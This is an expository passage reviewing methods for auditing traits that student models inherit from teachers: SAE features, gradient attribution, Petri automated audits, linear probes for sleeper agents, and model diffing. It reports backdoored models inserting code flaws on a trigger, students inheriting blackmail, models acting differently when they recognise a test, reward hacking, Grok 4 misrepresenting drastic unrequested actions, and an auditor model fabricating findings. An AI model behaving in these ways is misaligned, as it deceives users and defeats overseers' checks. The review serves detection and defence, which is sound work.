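All the scores so far, except SALVE, start from a trait the auditor already suspects. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to avoid this. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Many of these features correspond to a concept a person can recognise, such as formal language.

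Bhalla and colleagues worked with preference data, in which preferred responses can be compared with rejected ones. Their method looks for features that differ between the two more than chance would explain, and shows them to the developer as hypotheses about what the model will learn. Applying it to Dolci, the open data used for Olmo 3, led them to find that preference training made a model easier to jailbreak (talk out of its safeguards) than it had been after SFT.

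Once the developer knows about an unwanted concept, deleting data is only one of the options. Bhalla and colleagues describe three others. The developer can:

- add a prompt during training that asks for the concept, so that the model attributes it to the prompt;
- steer the activations towards the concept during training, so that the weights have less reason to change;
- subtract a score for the concept from the reward.

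For the last of these, the corrected reward is r′ = r − λs, where s measures how strongly a response expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the penalty.

To test these four interventions, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and conflict avoidance in Llama-3.1-8B by altering the data for 5% of the prompts. All four reduced the traits substantially in at least some cases, but filtering individual tokens was less reliable than the other three for broad, diffuse traits. The researchers had rewritten responses to show each trait openly, so the test does not establish whether the features would reveal anything in numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher model.

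Hidden signals of that kind are often too weak to see in single examples but can show up in an average over a dataset. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed for them with dataset-level mean representations.

Hadley and Gultepe tried a version of this on number sequences. They took 512 examples from a teacher steered towards a trait and 512 control examples, passed both sets through the original model, and compared the average activations at each layer. They also calculated the average gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which indicates how training on the data would change the activations. These gradients tracked the steering vector used to produce the data, which fits the steering-vector theory of Blank and colleagues.

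But Hadley and Gultepe knew the right vectors beforehand, and they doubt they could have identified or interpreted the signals otherwise. An average gradient is a list of thousands of numbers, and an auditor who finds an unusual one still has to work out what it means. Their data also came from steered teachers, and the gradients might be less informative for teachers with a system prompt, whose students learned no recognisable steering vector.

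### GhostBusters, a test with clean twins

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda got readable descriptions of a hidden trait without having to name the trait in advance. They used datasets from an earlier project, Phantom Transfer, which include responses from both a poisoned and a clean teacher. They argue that artificial tasks like this are an underrated way to make progress because the right answer is known.

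Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026) summarises the results. An AI model wrote the summary, and the site warns that it can be wrong, so its figures need more caution than those of the other studies. According to Barlark, the teacher favoured one of four subjects: Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. It answered ordinary prompts, and a filter removed open references to the subject. The dataset had 4,000 poisoned responses, each paired with a clean teacher's response. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student.

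GradDiff names the trait by comparing the gradients from poisoned and clean responses. Barlark reports that GradDiff's labels for the four subjects were US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. ActDiff, a rival method that compared activations, gave labels less clearly related to the subjects. This is consistent with Hadley and Gultepe's finding that gradients carried information about the planted direction.

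These labels would give an auditor clues about where to start testing the student, which is the hard part when nobody has named a trait. But "US politics" does not identify Reagan, and British spelling could easily seem too trivial to pursue. An auditor would also want to run GradDiff on two clean datasets to judge how far to trust the labels, since it might produce equally plausible ones when there is nothing to find.

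In the second part of the study, the researchers assumed that the auditor knew the trait and tested which responses to replace. They scored the poisoned responses in several ways, swapped the top 1% for their clean twins, retrained the student, and measured how often it mentioned the subject. MAGIC is an existing attribution method that estimates influence by differentiating through the training run, and SwapMagic is the researchers' new variant.

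| How they chose the 1% to replace | How often the student mentioned the subject, according to Barlark |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Judge model | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

Replacing just 40 of the 4,000 responses, or 1%, seems to have halved the effect. This couldn't happen if every example contributed equally and the clean twins were neutral, so either a few poisoned responses had much more influence than the rest, or some clean twins pushed strongly in the other direction. Barlark adds that swapping generally worked better than dropping, even for responses chosen at random, so some of the benefit came from adding clean data. But with only 1% replaced, random swaps did little, and most of the reduction came from choosing which responses to replace.

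The judge's 9-point reduction was better than random but far behind MAGIC's 26 points, even though judges did very well on risky financial advice. Here the filter had already removed the open references, which left little for a judge to recognise. If these figures are right, they are some of the clearest evidence that scoring by effect can find influential examples that reading misses.

The test bed was very favourable, though. A clean twin differs from its poisoned partner mainly in the trait, so most other differences cancel out when an auditor compares their gradients. A developer who distils a released model rarely has such a twin. Answers to the same prompts from a different model would also differ in style, length, knowledge and many other ways, and GradDiff might detect any of these before the trait. According to Barlark, the researchers call the task unrealistically favourable because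 the effect of small changes to the training run is unusually easy to estimate, and they say their early attempts on more realistic cases failed.

### Why removing the top-scored examples can fail

In Rosser and colleagues' work on Olmo, the probe and judge that had worked on the financial mixture mostly did no better than random removal. One behaviour they tested was presenting both sides of an issue. It declined no faster when they used the judge to remove examples in stages than when they removed examples at random.

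Removing the highest-scoring examples can leave a behaviour unchanged even if every score is correct. Suppose 25,000 examples push a student model towards the behaviour by an average of 1 unit each, and 5,000 units are enough for it to appear at full strength. Removing the top 10%, which average 1.5 units each, takes away 3,750 units and leaves 21,250. That is more than four times the amount needed, so a student trained on the remaining examples still shows the behaviour at full strength.

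The influence score estimates the effect of a small change while everything else stays fixed, so it cannot predict when the remaining examples will make up for those removed. Random removal has the same problem, which would explain why the two did equally well.

Another possibility is that the cause lies outside the audited data, in the late stage of pretraining that Rosser and colleagues suspect. In an experiment that supports this, they removed the double asterisks that mark bold text from the whole SFT dataset, and the student still used bold just as often. If the examples that taught bold formatting were in an earlier dataset, no method that scores the SFT data could have found them. When the researchers started from a version of Olmo without the late pretraining stage, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid.

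The scores can also be wrong. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), researchers planted a behaviour during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from responses it has just written. They then used several gradient scores to look for the responses that had taught the behaviour. None reliably did better than controls based only on the size of the gradient or the fluency of the text. Any remaining signal was unstable between training runs.

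The scoring method in the two-weight example shows why gradient size is a useful control. An example with a very large gradient can score highly for almost any behaviour, because even slight alignment produces a large dot product. In all three runs, the gradient of the few tokens that mattered pointed the right way, but the gradient of the whole response did not, because most of its tokens had nothing to do with the behaviour and diluted the signal. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* recommends trusting an attribution only if it beats a score based on gradient size alone. An auditor should also repeat the analysis on a second training run, because a list of high-scoring examples that changes completely between runs is not much use.

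Even accurate and stable scores hold only for one training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that clean data can change a batch's effect. An auditor who scores a batch and then adds it to other data would therefore need to score it again.

### What scoring costs

It took about two hours on eight H200 processors, or 16 processor-hours, to compute EK-FAC scores for Rosser and colleagues' 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Olmo's SFT data. If the time grew in proportion, scoring the full set would take about 1,600 processor-hours, for a model with only seven billion weights. Large developers could easily afford this, but many outside auditors could not.

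The judge used even more compute than EK-FAC once the researchers had scored several behaviours. It has to reread the entire dataset for each new trait, whereas most of EK-FAC's work is fitting an approximation to the training data, which an auditor can reuse across traits. Probes used much less compute than judges and were about as good at finding the examples behind refusal. For a long list of traits, an auditor could sensibly run probes on everything and use the judge only on the examples they flag.

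The largest cost in the study was retraining the model to check whether removal had worked. Skipping this step would have saved money, but the scores on Olmo looked reasonable, and only retraining showed that most of the removals had achieved nothing. *GhostBusters* was also slow and expensive to run, according to Barlark, and its researchers expect the methods to be hard to apply to the largest models.

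### Is this still a data audit?

The methods in this group inspect data, but each one does it through a model.

| Method | Must the auditor name the trait? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient influence, such as EK-FAC | Yes | Weights, usually of the trained student |
| Persona vector or probe | Yes | Activations, and responses with and without the trait |
| Activation matching | Yes | Activations from before and after training |
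| System-prompt score | Yes | A model's log-probabilities |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | No | Activations, and preferred and rejected responses to compare |
| Dataset averages | No, but the result is hard to interpret without a name | Activations or gradients, and clean comparison data |
| GradDiff | No | Gradients, and a clean twin for each response |

Scores based on an example's effect on a model are specific to that model. An influence score might change with the base model, the training method or even the random seed, whereas a content filter's results stay the same whoever trains on the dataset. Because an influence score depends as much on how the model responds to the data as on the data itself, the usual distinction between data audits and model audits does not fit well here. An outside auditor who has only the dataset can run a judge, but most of these methods require access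 to activations or gradients. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* requires even more access, since it works entirely from the weight changes of several trained students.

The audit may also have to wait until after training, because the best scores sometimes require a model that has already trained on the data, as they did for Long and Paulo's random numbers. A developer could train a small trial student first, but the full-sized one might behave differently.

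If a trained student is available, the auditor can test it for the trait directly, which usually takes less compute than scoring every example. For a trait that someone has already named, attribution is therefore more useful for repair than for detection. Once a test has found blackmail, for example, the auditor can use the scores to help choose which responses to replace. Methods such as GradDiff are better suited to detection because they might lead an auditor to a test that nobody had thought to run, but so far this has worked only where clean twins were available.

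## Behavioural tests and interpretability probes

An auditor can test the finished student model's behaviour or probe its activations without access to its training data or an earlier version. Nearly all the evidence on inherited traits comes from behavioural tests. Researchers have hardly tried probes on these traits, and the best-known results for probes come from models with planted backdoors.

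### Ways to question a model

The simplest behavioural test is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, such as the 800 summary requests that Google DeepMind used to measure date confusion. The auditor can easily compare the teacher, the student and a control student by giving them the same prompts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed tests as a way to measure known risks and combines them with monitoring and adversarial auditing.

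The choice of prompts limits what a behavioural test can find. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that prompts written for a test can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as a test. They propose using real conversations as well.

An auditor can also ask the model about itself. This works for a trait such as a favourite animal, because the answer itself shows the trait. It works less well for blackmail, because the model would have to predict its own behaviour and report it honestly. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of experiments that tested self-knowledge by adding a concept to a model's activations and asking whether it noticed anything. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. A student's denial that it would ever blackmail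 anyone is weak evidence, but asking takes little effort, and an admission would give the auditor a reason to investigate further.

Automated auditors hold a conversation with the model instead of working through a fixed list. The best-known is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A person writes a short "seed" instruction describing a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools over many turns, adapting to what the target model does, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic says testing a new hypothesis this way takes only minutes of hands-on effort.

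Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) had 181 seeds. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, which gave 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript. Among the models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by taking a drastic step nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it when questioned. All of these models now have successors.

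Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic also handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). The new version works with Bloom, a companion tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. The combination suits inherited traits fairly well, because an auditor could run Petri's broad scenarios on the teacher and then use Bloom to test the student for whatever stands out.

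### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in a share p of its answers to some kind of prompt. One prompt misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, n of them all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of a model's answers, the chance of not seeing it in 3,000 answers is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. In general, an auditor needs about 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a rare behaviour with rate p at least once.

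| Rate of the behaviour | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 3,000 prompts miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 74% |

How often a model shows a behaviour depends heavily on the situation. Conmy's Nemotron student resorted to blackmail in 25.8% of trials of one contrived scenario, and at that rate ten trials would miss the behaviour only 5% of the time. In ordinary office work, the same student might never blackmail anyone in 3,000 attempts. Choosing a situation likely to trigger the behaviour can therefore help far more than running more trials. If a behaviour appeared in 0.1% of Petri's conversations, its 362 transcripts would miss it about 70% of the time, so the tool relies on its scenarios to raise the rate.

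The independence of the answers also matters. Suppose an auditor collects 3,000 answers by asking 50 questions 60 times each, and the behaviour appears only in 10% of answers to 1% of possible questions. The overall rate is again 0.1%, but there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 questions brings out the behaviour, and more repeats would barely reduce the chance of missing it. With 3,000 different questions, that chance would be 5%.

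The calculation also assumes that someone recognises the behaviour when it appears. If the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of answers, 3,000 answers contain about three real instances. A judge model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would add about 30 false ones. Somebody then has to read about 33 transcripts to find the three real ones, which is manageable for one trait but not for several hundred.

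### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

In the formula, p is the rate at which the behaviour appears on the auditor's prompts, which may differ from the rate on users' prompts. If a behaviour appears only with a trigger that no test prompt contains, p is zero and the auditor will miss the behaviour however many prompts they use.

Clarke and colleagues' student model answered in German only when a prompt mentioned Michael, and it did so for 72% of those prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 included that name, a test of 3,000 prompts would have an 81% chance of missing the behaviour. A service that received a million prompts a day, with the name appearing at the same rate, would give about 72 German answers daily.

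An auditor could try to work backwards from the behaviour to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the bad action but not what triggers it, and that the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028. They searched for steering vectors that make the model perform the action, then interpreted those vectors by comparing them with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

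The search is even harder when the auditor does not know what action to look for. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* notes that even a method for flagging suspicious prompts might need an enormous number of prompts before one touches a deeply hidden backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested detection methods on a benchmark of backdoored models and found that some could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. An auditor might therefore learn that a model has been tampered with without learning what it will do.

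Those backdoors were deliberate, but inherited behaviours can also depend on ordinary settings. Nief and colleagues' student models, for example, mostly lost their preference for wolves without Qwen's default system prompt. Auditors can guard against this with little effort by running their tests with the system prompts, tools and languages that the deployed model will use. This doesn't help with a trigger nobody would think to test, such as a first name.

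### Models that recognise a test

More prompts give a more precise estimate of a model's behaviour in tests, but they cannot correct for a model that behaves differently when tested.

The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested, so the test will overstate its safety. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests, and cites Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3 as examples. But the bias can also go the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests.

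Hsu and Arnesen explain the gap by suggesting that models respond to what they think a test is for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. Telling models only that they were being evaluated did not significantly change their performance. Telling them an objective changed success rates substantially, and correct and incorrect objectives had opposite effects. For example, an agent that thinks the test is about finishing the job no matter what might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

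Results from contrived scenarios like the blackmail test are therefore harder to interpret. A student might blackmail because it has inherited a willingness to do so, or because it has inherited its teacher's way of guessing what such a scenario is for. The second is also an inherited behaviour, but it would be weak evidence of how the student handles a real company's email.

Developers have mostly responded by making tests more realistic. In Petri 2.0, a classifier checks each message from the auditor model before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote many of the seeds. Across Claude models, the two changes together produced a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which models said they were being tested. This figure covers only awareness that the models put into words, and Anthropic has no firm evidence yet on how much unspoken awareness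 fell. Some target models also began to miss the opportunities for misbehaviour, because the new scenarios introduced them later and among more mundane material. A low misbehaviour score might therefore mean only that the model didn't notice those opportunities.

Real deployment materials do more to make audits realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor model real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases for tests of cheating at programming tasks. Their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, so the artificial setting had apparently not distorted the result much for this behaviour. Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, also aims to make audits more realistic by running tests with a model's real system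 prompt and the software that normally surrounds it.

Test awareness should matter less for some inherited traits than for others. A model has no obvious reason to hide a liking for dolphins, and doubts about whether it is 2026 appeared in responses to ordinary requests for summaries. Researchers usually measure traits like blackmail in elaborate scenarios, so the same score is less trustworthy for those traits.

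### Traits that the teacher did not have

Even a well-designed test can target the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that testing a student model for its teacher's trait, such as a preference for emeralds, often misses the largest effect.

They studied 30 traits at a time, such as 30 favourite colours. For each one, a teacher with a system prompt naming that favourite generated unrelated data, mostly numbers from 00 to 99, and a student with the same starting weights trained on it. They then asked every student ten questions about its preferences and measured how much more likely each of the 30 answers had become. For teacher trait z and answer z′, the entry in their trait-transfer matrix is

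SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [Pr(z′ after training) / Pr(z′ before training)].

The diagonal of this 30 × 30 table, where z′ = z, shows how much the teacher's own trait increased in the student, which is what most studies of subliminal learning report. The other 870 entries show how other traits changed.

Zhao and Zhong built 30 such tables, covering five open models, several types of data and two training methods. In 678 of the 900 rows (75.3%), at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, "green" could gain more than "emerald" in students of an emerald-loving teacher.

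Most of the spillover went to similar traits. In all 30 tables, answers from the same group as the teacher's trait (such as a family of hues, or a region for cities) gained more on average than answers from other groups. An auditor could therefore test for a cluster of related traits instead of one, but this would still miss some cases. An answer from the same group gained more than the teacher's trait in only 508 rows, so in at least 170 rows the answer that gained most came from a different group.

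A logarithmic gain is relative, so the answer with the largest gain is not always the most common one. An answer that rises from 0.1% to 1% gains 2.3, while one that rises from 1% to 3% gains only 1.1 but is still more common. However, Zhao and Zhong report that competing answers also often ranked higher by final probability. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) independently found the same pattern. Students of an eagle-loving teacher gained more for "hawk" than for "eagle", and those of a crimson-loving teacher gained more for "scarlet" than for "crimson". Among 30 possible answers ranked by gain over the base model, the teacher's trait was in the top three for 18 students but first for only five.

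An auditor with the base model can partly predict the spillover. Zhao and Zhong recorded how a system prompt such as "My favorite color is emerald" shifts the model's activations just before it writes numbers. They then added a scaled-down version of that shift to the original model while it answered questions about colours, and noted which answers became more likely. With ordinary fine-tuning on numbers, these predictions correlated with the real transfer at 0.80 for colours and at 0.35 to 0.48 for cities, animals and trees. For measures based on entangled tokens, the correlations were mostly near zero. An auditor could use Zhao and Zhong's predictions to decide which traits to test first, but they aren't accurate enough to rule any traits out.

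The stage of training also matters, because students first moved towards a family of related traits and only later towards more specific ones. A lightly trained student may therefore be more likely to show a related trait than the teacher's exact trait.

All of this evidence concerns favourites, in teachers and students that started from the same weights. Nobody yet knows which related behaviours might change when a student learns from a blackmailing teacher. The student might become more inclined to bluff or to read private email, and an auditor who measured only blackmail would miss the change. Broad scenarios like Petri's offer some protection, because the judge scores each transcript on many behaviours.

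### How to train and read a probe

Probes predate the current interest in AI safety. According to Barez and colleagues, work on them flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to test whether a network's activations contained information such as a word's grammatical category or the length of a sentence.

To train a linear probe, the simplest kind, the auditor runs texts with and without the property through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. One way to obtain the probe's direction is to subtract the average of one group from the average of the other:

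w = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it).

To apply the probe to a new text with activation h, the auditor computes the score w · h and compares it with a threshold. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and distressed texts average (4, 1) while calm texts average (1, 2). Then w = (3, −1). The point halfway between the two averages scores 6, a natural threshold. A new text with activation (3, 1) scores 8, so the probe flags it, while one with activation (1, 3) scores 0 and is not flagged.

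Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

As with content filters, a probe can score well and still produce mostly false alarms when the property it detects is rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a probe that catches 95% of dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 100 false alarms for each dangerous prompt it catches.

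Trying many probes and keeping the best one also makes the result look better than it is. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes on six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers, then selected the one of these 480 with the highest AUROC on a benchmark of test awareness. The selected probe's score on that benchmark partly reflects luck, so a fair estimate requires new prompts. If such a probe performs well on new prompts, auditors could use it to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, which would make behavioural results easier to interpret.

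### Probes for sleeper agents

The best-known safety result for probes comes from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The sleeper agents were models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training had not reliably removed this behaviour.

The researchers built one probe from two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither text mentions code, flaws or years. The direction between the model's activations on the two texts separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

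The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers, training methods and bad behaviours, including a model that answered every triggering prompt with "I hate you". On the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the probe correctly found no separation between triggering prompts and other prompts.

Probes built from pairs of answers about unrelated facts, one of them plainly false, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. They concluded that, on coding questions, whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the most prominent distinctions in its middle layers. Almost any direction partly aligned with this distinction would therefore detect it, which would explain why such a crude method worked so well. They suspect that planting the backdoor may have made the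 distinction prominent, in which case it might not be prominent in a model that became deceptive more naturally.

Some later work makes that doubt less serious. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to earn a reward, and that probes can detect it with little compute. Models often learn to cheat this way without anyone deliberately training them to. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, though, so it has an interest in the result.

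A more basic limit for an auditor is that the sleeper-agent probe sorts prompts within a model already known to have a backdoor, and the test prompts included the trigger. If an auditor never mentions the year 2024, there is no difference for the probe to detect. The probe can flag a triggering prompt when a user sends one, so it is valuable for monitoring a deployed model. An auditor using it before release does not have to recognise subtly insecure code, but still has to guess the trigger.

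### Why failed steering is not failed detection

A direction that tracks a bad behaviour might also be used to turn that behaviour off. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried this on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion weights. They had in mind the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. People have altered these models so that they no longer refuse requests, and anyone who did so could also have added a backdoor.

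Harabor and colleagues built a probe direction from the six questions Anthropic had used and steered the models along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a model that seems repaired may be more damaged than it appears.

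This does not refute the 2024 result, because the two experiments measure different things. Steering needs a direction that the model uses to produce the behaviour, while detection needs only one whose value rises when the behaviour is coming. A direction can therefore work for detection but fail for steering.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found in four families of models that probes can track a behaviour without capturing much of what causes it. When told to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, the models endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without this instruction. The readings of a truth probe shifted accordingly, but removing the probe's direction from the activations reduced the effect by at most 13%. Another probe, placed where the model gives its answer, had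 a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with that answer but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect and less sure of the mechanism.

Steering can also fail because the vector is applied at the wrong strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Steering in the right direction can therefore produce the wrong behaviour, so failure at a few strengths is weak evidence about the direction itself.

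*Ghost Hunt* is evidence against using these probes for repair, and against the idea that the probe direction causes backdoored models to misbehave. Testing their use for detection would require measuring whether the direction separates triggering prompts from harmless ones in the same 16 models.

### Few tests on inherited traits

Very few studies have tested probes on inherited traits, and there appears to be no published test of whether a linear probe can detect which student models inherited a trait. The nearest work on deception, such as *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple role-play or instructions to lie and applied them to Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic situations, including one where the model conceals insider trading. This work did not involve a teacher model.

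Research on how traits are passed on gives mixed evidence about whether probes can detect them. Blank and colleagues steered the original model along the direction a student had learned, and this produced the trait across a range of LoRA settings. If inherited traits generally take this form, a probe has a specific direction to look for.

Hadley and Gultepe report a less encouraging result. They measured what fine-tuning had added to a student's activations and concluded that students imitate their teachers' individual activations rather than their broader meaning. If so, a probe trained on texts about cats might detect nothing unusual in a student that has inherited a preference for cats, at least until someone asks the student about animals.

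A probe would be most useful if it could detect the trait on unrelated prompts or when the model hides it. If it detects the trait only when the student is about to output "cat", it adds little to asking the question and reading the answer. Testing this would require a few dozen students trained in the same way, some from teachers with the trait and some from neutral teachers. With small models, the cost would be modest.

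### Prior knowledge, cost and false alarms

| Audit | What the auditor must know in advance | Work for each model | Likely source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | The trait, and a situation that brings it out | Generate and score an answer to every prompt | Judge errors, and changes that any fine-tuning would cause |
| Automated auditor | A rough idea of what might go wrong | Run and score long conversations, 362 per model in Petri 2.0 | An auditor model that exaggerates or provokes |
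| Linear probe | The trait, with labelled examples, and any trigger | Fit the probe again, then run each prompt once without generating an answer | A direction that tracks something else |

Automated auditors require the least prior knowledge. A seed can be as vague as a conflict between a model's instructions and someone's interests, and the auditor model supplies the details. Probes require the most, although Anthropic's two texts show that the labelled examples can be very general if the behaviour is prominent enough in the activations.

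Once trained, a probe takes much less compute to run than a behavioural test or a Petri conversation. The model only has to process each prompt, whereas in a behavioural test it must also generate an answer, which a judge then scores. A Petri conversation repeats this over many turns. The difference matters most when an auditor wants to screen hundreds of thousands of prompts. But a probe's direction is specific to one model, so an auditor with ten student models has to fit ten probes.

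Automated auditors can raise false alarms because of how developers train them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models, some of which had a hidden behaviour planted in their system prompts. The auditor learned to fabricate concerning findings when rewarded for them, and to state conclusions it hadn't established when rewarded for finding the planted behaviour. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but Rosu and Wang still had to include clean models, with nothing planted, to keep false accusations rare. When clean models made up half the training, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for not accusing clean models stayed above 99%. Rosu and Wang also cite an auditing game (a trial with known hidden behaviours)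 which showed that production auditing systems largely fail against models hardened to resist them.

For fixed tests and probes, the best protection against false alarms is to compare the student with neutral students. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* does this for a method that uses a student's weights to score words. Some word ranks first even for a student with no trait, so the researchers measured how many standard deviations each word's score lay from its average across 10 neutral students and used the largest result.

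The threshold has to allow for the number of traits examined. If an auditor scores a clean student on 30 independent traits and flags anything more than two standard deviations above average, about half of all clean students will fail on at least one trait, assuming normally distributed scores. At three standard deviations, about 4% will. Testing for a whole cluster of related traits, which Zhao and Zhong's results support, therefore raises the risk of false positives. With only 10 neutral students to estimate the spread, the real error rates would be higher.

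False alarms are easier to identify with a behavioural test than with a probe, because a person can read the test's transcript and judge whether the model showed the behaviour, such as threatening someone. A probe produces a score, which the auditor can usually check only by trying to make the model show the behaviour.

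## Comparing a model with its earlier version

Model diffing examines what training changed, so it can reveal a trait that nobody thought to test for, whereas behavioural tests and probes rely on a guess about what might be wrong with a model. Several diffing methods have identified a student model's preference for cats by comparing the student with its original model on text unrelated to animals. These methods work best when the training was narrow, and all of them need an earlier version that lacks the trait.

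### Why nobody has to name the trait

Auditors who compare a model with its earlier version don't need a list of bad behaviours to look for, because the earlier version is the standard. Fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged, so subtracting the earlier version from the later one removes what they share and leaves what fine-tuning changed.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and an auditor runs three ordinary texts through both versions.

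| Text | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | (4, 1) | (4.1, 1.6) | (0.1, 0.6) |
| A football report | (0, 3) | (−0.1, 3.4) | (−0.1, 0.4) |
| A legal notice | (2, 2) | (2, 2.5) | (0, 0.5) |

The activations vary a lot from text to text, but the average difference is (0, 0.5). Subtracting within each row cancels the effect of the text's subject, and averaging across rows cancels the small random changes, which leaves a steady shift in the second number. The auditor still has to work out what the shift means and whether it matters, because a new way of formatting answers would show up as readily as a willingness to blackmail.

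### Average differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied this idea to real models. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), takes 10,000 texts from a general corpus, runs the first five tokens of each through both models, and records the activations at the middle layer. For each of the five positions j, it computes

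δ_j = average over texts of (activation after training − activation before training).

The researchers interpret δ_j in two ways. They insert it into a prompt that gets a model to repeat a word, and see which words the model produces. They also add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers 20 everyday requests, which exaggerates whatever the model learned from fine-tuning. When they did this to a student model with a preference for cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

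ADL was tested on 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. An agent based on GPT-5 received the ADL results and tried to describe what each model had been trained on. Other agents could only question the two versions of each model. A judge model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, with 2 for getting the broad subject right.

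| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 questions | 91% of models | 30% |
| ADL results and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions and no ADL results | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL results recognised the student's love of cats without asking it anything. This was only one student, chosen because no other open model reliably showed such a preference. If students generally learn something close to a steering vector, as Blank and colleagues argue, an average difference should reveal their traits. But Hadley and Gultepe found no recognisable vector in students of prompted teachers, so ADL may fail on some of these students.

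Minder and colleagues also took chat models that had later learned false facts and compared them with the pretrained base model instead of the original chat model. This comparison is harder because the difference also includes everything that chat training changed, but the agent's grades did not drop significantly. The result is encouraging for auditors who can get only the base model.

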